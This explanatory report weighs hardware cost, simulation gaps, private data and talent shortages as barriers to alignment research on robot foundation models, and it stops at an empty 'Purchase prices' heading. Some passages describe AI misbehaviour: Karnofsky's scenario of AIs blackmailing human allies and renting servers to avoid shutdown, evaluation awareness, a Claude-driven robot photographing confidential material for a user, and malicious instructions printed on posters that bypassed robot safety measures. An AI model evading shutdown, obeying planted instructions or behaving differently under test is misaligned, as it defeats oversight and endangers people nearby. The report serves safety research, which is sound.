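# Hardware cost, simulation gaps and data access as barriers to alignment research on robots

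## What alignment research on robots involves

A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that can control robots across many tasks. For decades, engineers instead built roughly one policy per job, a policy being any program or model that chooses a robot's next movements from its sensor readings. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained one model on data from several kinds of robot, then trained it further to fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. Most robot foundation models begin as networks trained on images and text from the web, similar to the networks behind chatbots. That origin makes them a subject for AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend and to respect limits that nobody thought to spell out.

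A person or a filter can usually check a chatbot's text before it has any effect, whereas a robot's output is movement, including where its hand goes, how hard it grips and when it lets go. Whether "clear the counter" is a harmless instruction depends on what is fragile or hot and who is within reach, and the robot has only its cameras and joint sensors to detect these things.

### Action safety and decision safety

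Action safety means avoiding collisions, excessive force and other harmful motion whatever the task. Decision safety means choosing an action that is right in its context. Suppose someone asks a household robot to put down a dishcloth, and the robot lays it gently on a hot stove, starting a fire. The robot has met the standards of action safety, because its arm hit nothing and used very little force, but it has failed at decision safety. A robot that picks the correct towel rail but strikes somebody's elbow on the way there has failed at action safety.

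Robotics researchers have long worked on action safety. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) note that until recently safety research on robots dealt mostly with collisions and hazards in a robot's immediate surroundings. Their term "semantic safety" is close to decision safety. It covers common-sense constraints too numerous to list, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves and peanuts away from people with nut allergies. Whether a robot should follow an instruction can also depend on context. In one of their examples, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

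An engineer can cap an arm's speed and force without knowing which model is issuing the commands. Those caps don't stop a robot from putting a cloth on a hot stove. To prevent that, some part of the system has to recognize that the burner is hot and that cloth burns. In a robot that runs on a foundation model, that part is usually the model, so alignment researchers can contribute most to decision safety, which concerns what the robot chooses to do. Some failures involve both the robot's motion and its decisions, such as handing someone a knife blade first, but most fall mainly under one or the other.

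### How a vision-language-action model is made

The most common type of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh et al., 2025) reserves the term for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

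Developers start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical one with three parts: an encoder that turns patches of an image into lists of numbers, a small network that converts those lists into the language model's input format, and a language model with 7 billion parameters. At this stage the model can describe a kitchen but cannot control a robot arm.

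A language model writes by choosing tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary, one after another. One way to add movement is to represent it as tokens too. The OpenVLA team described each movement with seven numbers and divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins, ignoring the most extreme 1% at either end. They replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins, then trained the model to predict the next token, as in ordinary language-model training. The resulting model is slow, producing about six actions a second on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card.

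The other way leaves the vocabulary alone and attaches a second, smaller network, the action expert, which outputs continuous numbers. Black and colleagues added one of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of 3 billion and trained it by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. Take a recorded stretch of movement $A$, 50 steps long, and random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and blend them:

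$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The network receives the blend together with the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and learns to predict the direction $A - \varepsilon$, which leads from the noise to the movement. To act, the system draws fresh noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along the predicted direction $v$:

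$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v$$

After the tenth step it has a smooth "chunk" of 50 future actions, enough to control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. *ActionCache* (2026) sorts VLAs into these two classes and puts many recent ones in the second. Physical Intelligence (2025), the company behind π0, reports that a token-based version of the model follows language somewhat better but costs four to five times as much to run.

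Both designs learn from demonstrations, which are mostly recorded through teleoperation, where a person steers the robot remotely. Each recorded attempt at a task, with its camera video and robot movements, is an episode. Developers usually train a model on a broad mixture of episodes first, then fine-tune it by continuing training on a smaller, cleaner set. Black and colleagues argue for using both because a model trained only on clean demonstrations has few mistakes to learn from and never learns to recover from one, while a model trained only on the messy mixture moves inefficiently.

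Neither training objective refers to harm. The network learns to reproduce what the operators did. If a VLA keeps cloths off stoves, it does so either because the operators did so in the recorded demonstrations or because the original vision-language model had learned this from the web. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that web knowledge still controls the robot's movements after fine-tuning.

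### One control step

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to follow a single step from camera to motor. The robot is a bimanual station, a fixed pair of arms with cameras, used for both collecting data and testing policies. One camera points down at the table, and each wrist carries another.

1. The three cameras each supply an image, which the software reduces to 224 by 224 pixels. The arms report 14 numbers, one for each of six joints and a gripper on either side. The instruction arrives as text.
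2. A vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters processes all of this once. A pooling layer squeezes the result into eight lists of 512 numbers.
3. An action network of only 45 million parameters takes those lists and the joint readings, starts from noise, and refines it in ten steps.
4. Out come 30 future sets of joint positions, 420 numbers in all. The arms work through them at 30 per second, so one chunk covers a second of movement.

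The whole computation takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a newer gaming card. The arms spend roughly twice that long on each of the 30 positions. The software computes the next chunk while the arms are still moving through the current one, and it holds the first few positions fixed so that the motion doesn't jerk from one plan to another. These input and output sizes are fairly standard. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model descended from π0 that also takes in three images of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 30 steps.

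The 420 numbers come with no accompanying text. To stop the cloth from reaching the stove, a monitor would have to use joint positions and images to work out where the cloth was going, in well under a second.

Some systems contain a readable stage. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present a Google model that talks with people, plans a task in steps and then hands the movement to a separate VLA, so much of the decision-making happens outside the network that controls movement. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, operate a simulated robot through software tools. On 14 household tasks, it met 64% of the goal conditions on average, against 11% for their VLA. They chose those tasks because the agent had already beaten the VLA on them in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage, but the result shows that language models can now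 run a robot, at least in simulation. Existing methods for monitoring language models should be much easier to apply to such an agent than to a VLA.

Not every new robot foundation model is a VLA. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduces NVIDIA's GR00T 2 as a "world action model". The name alludes to world models, which learn to predict what the robot will see or what will happen after a given action.

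### Simulators and open weights

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move and draws what the cameras would show. Allshire and colleagues rebuilt their two-arm station in a simulator called MuJoCo, so that the same policy can drive either the real arms or the simulated ones. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the two settings, and it depends heavily on what the simulator models. Cloth, for instance, is harder to simulate than a rigid block. Docca describes the open-source physics engine Newton as a way to bring cloth and cables into NVIDIA's robot-training software. A researcher working on the dishcloth problem would need only cloth that drapes plausibly and a check for whether it touches the burner, not simulated fire.

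A model has open weights if anyone can download, inspect and modify its parameters. Physical Intelligence released π0 with open weights in February 2025, along with code for fine-tuning it and running it in simulators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), by contrast, describes a VLA available only to selected testers. Even when a model's weights are open, some of the data used to train it may not be. The OpenVLA team published its robot data, code and weights, but built the model on image encoders and a language model whose developers had released the weights and kept the training data private.

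### Four kinds of research

**Testing behaviour** means putting a model in a situation and recording what it does. The cheapest tests need no robot. Sermanet and colleagues show a model a picture and an instruction and ask whether the instruction is undesirable, which tests the model's judgement but not how it would move a robot's arm. Testing the arm requires a simulator or a robot, and usually a new scoring rule. In the household benchmark that Larchenko and colleagues entered, for example, the score is the share of goal conditions met at the end, so a robot could get full marks even if it scorched a cloth while tidying the kitchen. Testers also have to consider evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, because it may change how the model behaves.

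**Interpreting internals** means examining the inside of a network to find out what drives its output. While debugging, Larchenko and colleagues plotted which parts of the camera images their action network drew on. The same few patches stood out in every frame, whatever the scene, and twelve patches received about a third of all the attention paid to images. The cause was an artefact in the pretrained image encoder. After they edited the network to remove it, the highlighted areas followed the gripper and the object it was reaching for. They had no evidence that the robot performed any better, but they could now see something of what it was responding to. Work like this requires access to the weights, but much of it can be done with recorded images.

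Alignment researchers also want to change what a model does, and **training for safety** is any further training with that aim. They could use a technique from ordinary robot learning. Allshire and colleagues let a policy try to fold a box, had an operator take over whenever it got into trouble, and trained the policy on the results, in rounds of 60 to 90 minutes of data. For safety training, an operator could take over when the robot moves a cloth toward a stove. The researcher then needs a simulator or a robot to test whether the training worked.

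**Auditing training data** means searching the demonstrations for habits or accidental cues that a model could learn. The box-folding team found one such cue after recording the original demonstrations inside a walled enclosure and the corrections outside it. A policy trained on the corrections alone got worse, which the team attributed partly to the policy exploiting this difference. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little chance of guessing the reason.

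| Research | Robot | Simulator | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | For contact, force and final checks | For most tests of movement | No, if someone else hosts the model | No |
| Interpreting internals | No | To check that a finding affects movement | Yes | A sample of episodes |
| Training for safety | For final checks | Yes, unless a robot is at hand | Yes, or a hosted training service | Yes, old or new |
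| Auditing training data | No | Only to test a suspected cue | Only to test a suspected cue | Yes |

### What a language-model researcher needs

Someone new to language-model safety can start with API access, which lets a program send text to a company's hosted model and receive its reply. A small open model and a modest GPU are enough to start studying a model's internals.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have similar computing needs. Physical Intelligence lists more than 8 GB of GPU memory for running its π0 models and more than 22.5 GB for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals fixed. One RTX 4090 is enough for either. Full fine-tuning takes more than 70 GB, which requires a data-centre card. The company also found that 1 to 20 hours of demonstrations were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks, but recording them requires a robot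 and someone to operate it.

The larger difference is that a VLA's output has to be carried out before researchers can study the resulting behaviour. A language model's reply is already the behaviour under study, and a researcher can collect ten thousand replies overnight. A VLA outputs numbers that have to move something, and the movement changes the next set of images the model receives. Recorded video can't replace this process beyond the first moments, because once the policy departs from what the original operator did, the recording no longer matches the scene. Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task on real arms for each model they compared, and objects had to be put back in place between trials. Simulation removes the manual resetting but can be slow. Larchenko and colleagues report as an achievement that six simulators sharing one GPU had a combined speed faster than real time.

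## The case that robots, simulators and data keep alignment researchers away

Few alignment researchers work on robot foundation models, and one explanation is that the work costs too much to start. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking made that case in mid-2026, when they founded the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit meant to bring more people into the field. In their white paper, *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, they argue that these models could do serious harm, that almost nobody is working to prevent it, and that newcomers could make progress quickly. In 2025, they published what they describe as the first study to interpret the internals of a vision-language-action model and use them to steer it.

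### A shortage of people, then a shortage of robots

The first barrier Häon and Stocking describe is a "severe talent bottleneck". They say the ideal researcher would know robotics, the alignment of foundation models and safety engineering, and that few labs or university departments have that mix. They call hardware the "second bottleneck" and say it compounds the first. Language-model researchers can often get by with an API and a consumer GPU, but Häon and Stocking argue that meaningful safety work on robot foundation models typically takes a physical robot, simulation infrastructure, and enough computing power to train and test policies at scale. "Few academic groups have all of these simultaneously," they write, and the groups that do are mostly trying to make robots more capable.

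When the founders sum up their plans, they list three bottlenecks: talent, coordination and accessibility, by which they mean the lack of a course for newcomers. They don't list hardware or go as far as blaming the price of robots, though they plan to lend equipment to fellows and workshop finalists. They give no figures for either shortage, so the ranking is the judgement of two people who have done this research, and it doesn't show how much a free robot would help.

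### From cost to neglect

The white paper doesn't set the argument out in order, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Safety research on robots costs more to start than safety research on language models.
2. Newcomers therefore pick language models, or join robotics groups that work on capabilities.
3. With few people and costly equipment, safety tests cover few situations.
4. Researchers seldom try language-model safety methods on robots, so nobody learns whether they work there.

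Work by robotics researchers who were not writing about alignment supports the claim about cost. Allshire and colleagues call evaluation on real robots expensive and logistically demanding. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, say that existing real-world tests either need expensive hardware or make researchers send their models to someone else's lab and wait. They offer a single-arm kit that costs about $1,050, so for some experiments the purchase price need not keep anyone out. Labour is harder to eliminate, because their full test takes 270 physical trials per model and a person has to line up the objects with a reference image before each one. If a trial took two minutes, including setup, testing one model would take nine hours.

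There is much less evidence for the claim about newcomers' choices. Häon and Stocking describe early-career researchers in fields such as control and computer vision who know about the safety concerns but end up working on capabilities anyway. They attribute this to the lack of a "structured pathway". They credit mentoring programmes such as MATS with helping hundreds of researchers in language-model safety find mentors and publish, but robot safety has no equivalent. Many people trained in robotics already have access to a robot, so cost is a more plausible explanation for the choices of language-model researchers who have a GPU but no lab. The white paper has no survey or other data on what those researchers would do if someone lent them a robot.

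By the founders' count, companies building robot foundation models and humanoid robots have raised over $18.7 billion, while dedicated funding for the safety of these models, as far as they know, "rounds to zero". This is good evidence of neglect but little evidence of its cause. Capabilities researchers need the same robots, yet Docca reports that the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) drew thousands of submissions. High costs can explain the imbalance only if funders cover them for capabilities research but not for safety research.

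Thin test coverage matters most to the founders' case because they fear a model that does well in every test and then causes harm in a situation the tests left out. Published success rates for robot foundation models are around 80% to 90% on controlled benchmarks, but Häon and Stocking expect companies to fix ordinary failures, since few people would keep a home robot that failed at one task in five. Chatbot developers try to prevent unexpected harmful failures by training and testing their models on a very wide range of situations, and their safeguards still fail in unusual ones. On robots, each situation takes far more work to set up. Testing a single model on the dishcloth instruction in 1,000 kitchen arrangements, with 15 two-minute trials in each, would take 500 hours.

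Cost only partly explains the thin coverage. According to *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, almost all safety benchmarks for robots run in simulation, real laboratories offer a "tiny" sample of the world, and nobody could ethically stage the events that matter most. Even if robots were free, researchers could not test how one behaves with a knife beside a real toddler.

As for methods, researchers have tried a few on robots already. Häon and Stocking point to three examples:

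- Researchers have carried over techniques for reading and steering a network's internal activity, including in the founders' own study.
- Control engineers have a method for calculating which states a machine must avoid if it is to stay safe. They are extending it from hand-written descriptions of the world to the representations that a network learns.
- Evaluators have adapted tests built on written constitutions, first developed for chatbots, to questions about physical hazards.

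The founders use these examples to argue that a newcomer could produce publishable work within a single research cycle. That argument fits poorly with the claim that meaningful work typically requires a robot, a simulator and large-scale computing.

Their argument that text-only tests can't replace tests on robots is stronger. They cite an experiment in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material and handed it to the user. They write that the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The experiment shows that a model's refusal in one setting may not carry over to another. It doesn't show how a VLA would behave, because it used a general-purpose language model.

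### The case for real robots from the start

A second new organisation, Convergent Robotics, plans to skip the cheaper substitutes and use "physical eval environments and real robots from the beginning". Its founders, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, endorse Häon and Stocking's arguments. The founders expect advanced models to develop evaluation awareness and to associate simulated scenes with tests. A robot that kept cloths off simulated stoves might then behave differently in a real kitchen.

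Alt and colleagues doubt that simulators will remain a reliable way to test for safety. If they're right, the hardware problem gets worse, because a researcher who can't afford a robot can now turn to a simulator. They also accept that realistic physical tests are expensive and need new methods and infrastructure. They argue that training and testing for safety both need many rare situations, and that producing realistic ones artificially is an unsolved problem across robotics. Their prediction about evaluation awareness is an extrapolation from language models, and they don't report observing it in a robot foundation model.

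People who make this case have better evidence that the physical world contains hazards that text-only tests miss. In trials they cite, researchers put malicious instructions on posters and bags where a robot's cameras would pick them up. The attacks got past language-based safety measures and kept working when the lighting, distance and viewing angle changed. A lab can print such a poster for almost nothing, but it needs a robot or a very good simulator to test how a robot responds.

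Alt and colleagues describe a field so young that its members don't yet know which questions to ask. Their post supports the claims that physical tests are expensive and that simulators may mislead. But they don't claim that cost keeps alignment researchers away, and their post doesn't explain researchers' career choices.

### Private data and results that outsiders can't reproduce

Robotics researchers also complain about data. Allshire and colleagues write that progress at the frontier of robot manipulation "remains opaque". Companies often develop the leading systems on proprietary datasets and rarely describe the training in enough detail for others to reproduce the results or work out which design choices mattered. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) contains a similar complaint about closed data, with Physical Intelligence's π series as its example.

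Both teams wanted to build better robots, but closed data also hampers audits of training data. If a robot kept putting cloths on stoves, an obvious experiment would be to remove the demonstrations that might have taught it to, retrain the model and see whether the behavior stopped. Outsiders can't do that without the data.

Both papers also offer a partial remedy. The VLA in *Beyond Data Scaling* uses only public data and a 16-GPU setup, which is small for a company but large for an independent researcher. Allshire and colleagues released 3,553 hours of demonstrations along with their code. But they made most of their comparisons between model designs on an internal 7,000-hour collection, before the public dataset was final. Outsiders can therefore train a model on the released data but can't exactly repeat the experiments behind its design.

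Private data is a weaker explanation than hardware for why alignment researchers stay away from robots. Häon and Stocking barely mention it. When they discuss data as a limit on safety research, their main point is that open robot datasets may be too small and narrow for one interpretability technique.

### Proposed remedies and progress by December 2026

The Physical AI Safety Institute, based in San Francisco, plans to run a fellowship rather than become a research lab. Häon and Stocking reason that five staff researchers might write excellent papers but would probably have done good work elsewhere, whereas a fellowship could train thirty people a year and send them to companies and universities. The fellowship is modelled on MATS, with 12-week cohorts that would provide a stipend, mentors, computing power and access to physical robots. Applicants would need a strong background in robotics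 or machine learning but no previous safety research. One proposed project needs a physical robot because it would test whether safe behaviour learned in simulation, such as limiting force, carries over to hardware.

The institute also plans two workshops a year alongside major robotics conferences. Some would include a technical challenge, such as finding the smallest change to a camera image or an instruction that makes a simulated robot do something unsafe. Teams would receive cloud computing credits, and the institute's staff would run the finalists' entries on real hardware. This would probably make fuller use of each robot than the institute's other ideas, since one machine could serve many teams. A free online course would follow in 2027, with coding exercises in open-source simulators where possible.

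So far the institute has received a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and scheduled its first workshop for 12 November 2026 at CoRL in Austin. Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026* invited four-page papers on interpretability, alignment and control, and listed speakers from universities, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. The call offered workshop participants poster space and short talks but no computing credits or robot time, so it did little about the hardware shortage. On 31 August the fellowship was still collecting expressions of interest. The institute does not appear to have announced a first cohort or published results from the workshop by early December.

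Part of the reasoning behind the workshops was already out of date. Häon and Stocking write that robotics conferences usually treat safety as a matter of collisions and force. But in July 2026, the conference Robotics: Science and Systems hosted *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots* (2026), a workshop that also covered decision safety. Its organisers give the example of a robot that must not break an egg while shopping but has to break one to make an omelette.

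Convergent Robotics plans to do its own research, mainly red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Alt and colleagues want to red-team leading robot foundation models on physical hardware and work directly with the companies that build the models and the robots. That cooperation matters because some of these models are closed to outsiders.

Convergent's founders describe their first step as helping to organise a workshop on safe physical AI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bremen in August 2026. The preliminary schedule had room for 16 short papers, 20 to 24 posters and mentoring for early-career researchers (IJCAI, 2026). Convergent is looking for collaborators in areas including biosecurity, cybersecurity and manufacturing. It does not appear to have published any red-teaming results by early December.

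## The case that access is not the main obstacle

Alignment researchers might not work on robots even if robots were free. Some may think the worst dangers lie elsewhere, or expect safety work on language models to cover robots too. Others may be willing but have nobody to supervise or pay them. If these are the main reasons, cheaper robots would bring few new people into the field.

### Robots as a lower priority

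Many people who worry about AI catastrophes assume that an AI needs no body to be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky explains this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. He imagines a vast number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, trying to overthrow humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The AIs could make money by trading, recruit or blackmail human allies, and get those allies to rent servers where nobody would shut the AIs down. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

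A second premise is that advanced AI will solve robotics later. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes superintelligent systems in a data centre taking control of existing robots and using them to build more. Before that, they might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, debates the state of robotics with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra suspects that the software in today's humanoid robots is worse than the hardware, in which case better general models would remove much of the difficulty. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. He says that robot hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week would never pay for itself.

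Karnofsky, Kokotajlo and Cotra supply the premises of the priority argument, but none of them concludes in the work cited here that alignment researchers should not work on robots. Karnofsky even expects AI systems to eventually control large numbers of robots and weapons. The conclusion appears mostly in writing by people who reject it. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* describes robots as "too concrete and present" for researchers focused on global catastrophe, yet too systemic for those who work on everyday harms. This plausibly explains why both groups neglect robots, but it comes from critics and doesn't indicate how many researchers think this way.

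Häon and Stocking answer the priority argument in a footnote. They think robots that handle objects reliably could arrive before language models and other AI without bodies can advance robotics research on their own. If so, nobody can count on a well-aligned language model to make robots safe in time.

Recent tests at Anthropic leave the order of those two developments open. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to connect to a robot dog's sensors and write programs to control it. The model took less than 10 minutes in total on the four tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees had both finished the year before. The faster team, which had help from an older Claude, had taken 181 minutes. But Opus 4.7 couldn't get the dog to nudge a beach ball back to its starting point in a controlled way. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language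 models a GPU and four hours to train their own controllers for simulated legged robots. Newer models generally trained better controllers, but none trained one that could get a humanoid up off the floor. In mid-2026, language models could do some of a robotics researcher's work far faster than non-experts but failed at other parts.

Alt and colleagues' reply depends less on timing. They argue that robotics is not a single problem that a superintelligent model could "solve", because acting in the world takes many physical and cognitive skills. They expect AI systems to acquire these skills during a transition in which companies increasingly deploy and train the systems in real settings. People could still influence how robots turn out during that period, even if language models do most of the research, provided the transition lasts long enough for safety work to matter.

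Another reply disputes that robots are peripheral to catastrophe. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, listed robotics among the field's "blind spots". Its post draws on Cotra's concept of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could run and expand their own power plants, mines and chip factories without human labour. Before reaching that point, an AI that turned on the people who maintain its hardware would undermine its own survival. Progress in robotics therefore affects how soon a lasting takeover becomes possible.

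Someone who accepts the takeover argument needn't start studying VLAs, however. Most of the questions on Coefficient Giving's list concern the pace of robotics, supply chains, military robots and competition between countries. A few are closer to alignment research, such as how monitoring and shutdown work once an AI has a body. An analyst can study supply chains without owning a robot, so the argument is a stronger reason to follow developments in robotics than to buy hardware.

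### Whether language-model safety carries over

Robots increasingly get their reasoning from language models, so making those models safer might make robots safer too. The best recent support for this view comes from Phillip Isola of MIT, who argues in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that a general-purpose model could soon use a robot as a tool, much as it already uses a calculator or a web browser. The model would run in the cloud, without tuning for each type of robot. Researchers used to object that language models were too slow for this and too weak at spatial and causal reasoning. Isola thinks those limitations are "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Fable and Astra, though he still sees problems with delay and reliability.

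Isola doesn't discuss alignment methods, but a fairly direct implication is that if Claude is steering the arm, anyone who makes Claude more careful has also worked on the robot's controller. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) similarly shows that general-purpose agents can handle a class of manipulation tasks that depend mainly on planning. Robots that run on such agents benefit directly when frontier models improve, and might also benefit from better safety training.

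Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that robots inherit language models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. A fix for the language model might therefore protect the robot too. They regard many of the risks from robots as extensions of risks from other AI, but they also describe new ones. For example, an attacker could arrange a scene that leads a vision-language-action model to make a dangerous movement, which defences designed for text alone or images alone would not anticipate.

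How much carries over depends partly on how much control the language model has. In Berman and colleagues' tests, models that controlled a simulated arm themselves completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, even with the simulator paused to give them time to respond. Controlling a legged robot in real time would have required about 83 commands a second, but the models produced fewer than one every two seconds. Later models are stronger, as GPT-6 Astra's results on simulated household tasks showed.

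The models did much better when they supervised a VLA by deciding whether to accept the movements it proposed. The combination still performed worse overall than the VLA alone, but the best supervisors closed most of the gap, and the strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself. Newer models were also better at recognising when a proposed action would fail. Safety work on language models has an obvious use in this arrangement, since the supervisor could reject a movement that takes a cloth toward a burner. Berman and colleagues didn't test whether it would do so, because they measured task success rather than avoidance of harm.

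Häon and Stocking reply that robot foundation models differ too much from chatbots for anyone to assume that safeguards will transfer. They warn that many interpretability techniques may not work on the action experts in many VLAs. In their own study, concepts from the original vision-language model survived fine-tuning and had some connection to the robot's behaviour, which is evidence for transfer. However, how those concepts combine with the model's new vocabulary of actions remains poorly understood.

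Training differs as well. Alt and colleagues cite π0.5, a successor to π0 that can work in kitchens it has never seen. They attribute this ability to the model's initial training on web data and to later training that included data from many robots and hand-labelled subtasks. They also cite evidence that alignment developed on text transfers poorly to models that combine text with other inputs, and that a model can identify a risk in the abstract yet act unsafely when that risk appears in a scene.

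They say they would see less need for special model-level safety methods if strong physical skills and an understanding of the physical world could emerge from text alone. Anthropic's results offer some support for that possibility, since Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress with the robot dog to general scaling rather than a concerted effort on robotics. But the results don't meet the condition, because Claude also works with images and the robot dog tasks didn't involve low-level motor control.

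If Isola is right that language models will end up steering robots directly, the objection about architecture is much weaker, but two others remain. A safeguard that works in a chat may still fail on a robot, as it did when Claude photographed confidential material for a user. The physical world also lacks some of the protections that software developers rely on. A developer can make a software agent wait for approval, test an action in a sandbox, or undo it afterwards. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* points out that nobody can pause a falling load while a human reviews the situation. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, because a robot may freeze while holding something hot, and a drone that stops will fall.

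A simulator can stand in for the sandbox, but it only estimates what will happen. The same post concedes that if safety results from a simulator reliably held for physical robots, evaluating those robots would become an ordinary benchmarking problem.

The carry-over argument is therefore good for robots whose decisions come from a general-purpose language model, and weaker for vision-language-action models (VLAs). Even for the first group, it applies better to how a robot chooses an action than to how that action can be stopped or reversed.

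### A shortage of people, mentors and money

The third explanation is that robot safety lacks researchers, supervisors and jobs, so a free robot would often go unused. Häon and Stocking's own ranking supports this by putting talent ahead of hardware. But they are founding a fellowship, which gives them a reason to see the problem as one a fellowship can fix.

Häon and Stocking's account of what newcomers face is more persuasive than the ranking alone. Someone entering the field has to piece together three bodies of work. The literature on industrial robots deals largely with collisions, courses on language-model safety leave out physical bodies, and papers on robot foundation models are almost all about capabilities. Having a robot arm doesn't help a newcomer connect them. Häon and Stocking also credit regular alignment workshops, run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, with helping language-model researchers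 agree on open problems and find collaborators. They write that no equivalent exists for robots. That has begun to change. The Bremen workshop invited papers on interpreting robot policies and on alignment for physical agents, according to IJCAI.

Coefficient Giving offers some independent evidence that people are scarce. It is looking for "general managers" to lead work in neglected areas, including robotics, and invites them to apply for funding. A funder that has to advertise for people probably doesn't already have many strong candidates. However, the people it finds "almost entirely absent" are those who would work out what progress in robotics means for catastrophic risk and competition between countries. That work requires different skills from technical research such as training a VLA to keep cloths off stoves.

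The same invitation bears on Häon and Stocking's claim that dedicated funding for the safety of robot foundation models "rounds to zero". Taken literally, the claim is slightly too strong:

- Their own institute has a seed grant.
- Coefficient Giving has opened a route to funding for work on robotics, though its interests extend well beyond technical safety.
- Companies pay some safety researchers directly. Häon's call for papers lists Vikas Sindhwani as the lead for robot safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

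The claim holds up as a statement about proportions, since even $10 million in safety grants would be about 0.05% of the $18.7 billion that companies have raised. Neither Häon and Stocking nor Coefficient Giving gives a total for safety spending, and company salaries are hard for outsiders to count. The comparison also overstates the imbalance somewhat, because the money companies raise has to cover manufacturing and other business costs as well as research.

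Scarce funding is hard to use as evidence that access is not the main obstacle, because a grant can buy a robot. For a researcher with no budget, expensive equipment and scarce funding are the same problem. The shortage of mentors is easier to separate from cost, but not completely, because people who can supervise robot experiments mostly work where there are robots. The institute's fellowship offers robots along with supervision, so Häon and Stocking evidently don't expect mentors and stipends to be enough for every project.

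### What each explanation predicts as access gets cheaper

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when robots, simulators, models and data become easier to get.

| Main obstacle | Likely result of cheaper access | What would attract more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of access | Language-model researchers without a robotics lab start publishing safety work on robots | Further falls in cost |
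| Low priority | Robotics research grows, but few alignment researchers join it | Evidence that robots matter to catastrophic risk |
| Belief in carry-over | Language-model teams add robot tests to their existing work, and few specialise in VLAs | Evidence that language-model safeguards fail on robots |
| Too few people, mentors and jobs | Cheap equipment goes mostly to capabilities research | Supervisors, courses and salaries |

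If lack of access is the main obstacle, lower prices should lead to more safety papers from people who previously had no robot to use. A rise in the total number of safety papers wouldn't be enough to show this, because the new authors might be roboticists who already had equipment. In that case, new workshops or funding would be a more likely cause than lower prices.

Publication counts would stay flat whether alignment researchers thought robots were unimportant or lacked mentors for the work. But a paid fellowship with good supervisors should attract few of them if they think robots are unimportant, and many more qualified applicants than it has places if they lack only mentors.

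Anthropic's recent work looks most like the carry-over pattern. The company could afford almost any robot, yet Berman and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation, used one type of real robot dog, and studied general-purpose language models. But Anthropic sells such models and has an obvious reason to test them, so its choices are weak evidence of what independent researchers would do.

The institute's fellowship is also a poor way to distinguish between these explanations, because it would relieve several shortages at once. A better test of whether access is the main obstacle would be to lend robots to language-model safety researchers who already have a salary and a supervisor, and count how many use them.

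## What a research robot costs to buy and run

A robot for such a loan could cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to $60,000. The cheapest useful ones are hobby arms. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training and running robot policies, puts the parts for one SO-100 or SO-101 arm at about €225 and for a two-armed version at about €550. Users can build these small arms from 3D-printed parts and inexpensive motors. A complete test setup costs more, and the single-arm kit from Huang and colleagues costs $1,050.

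### Purchase prices

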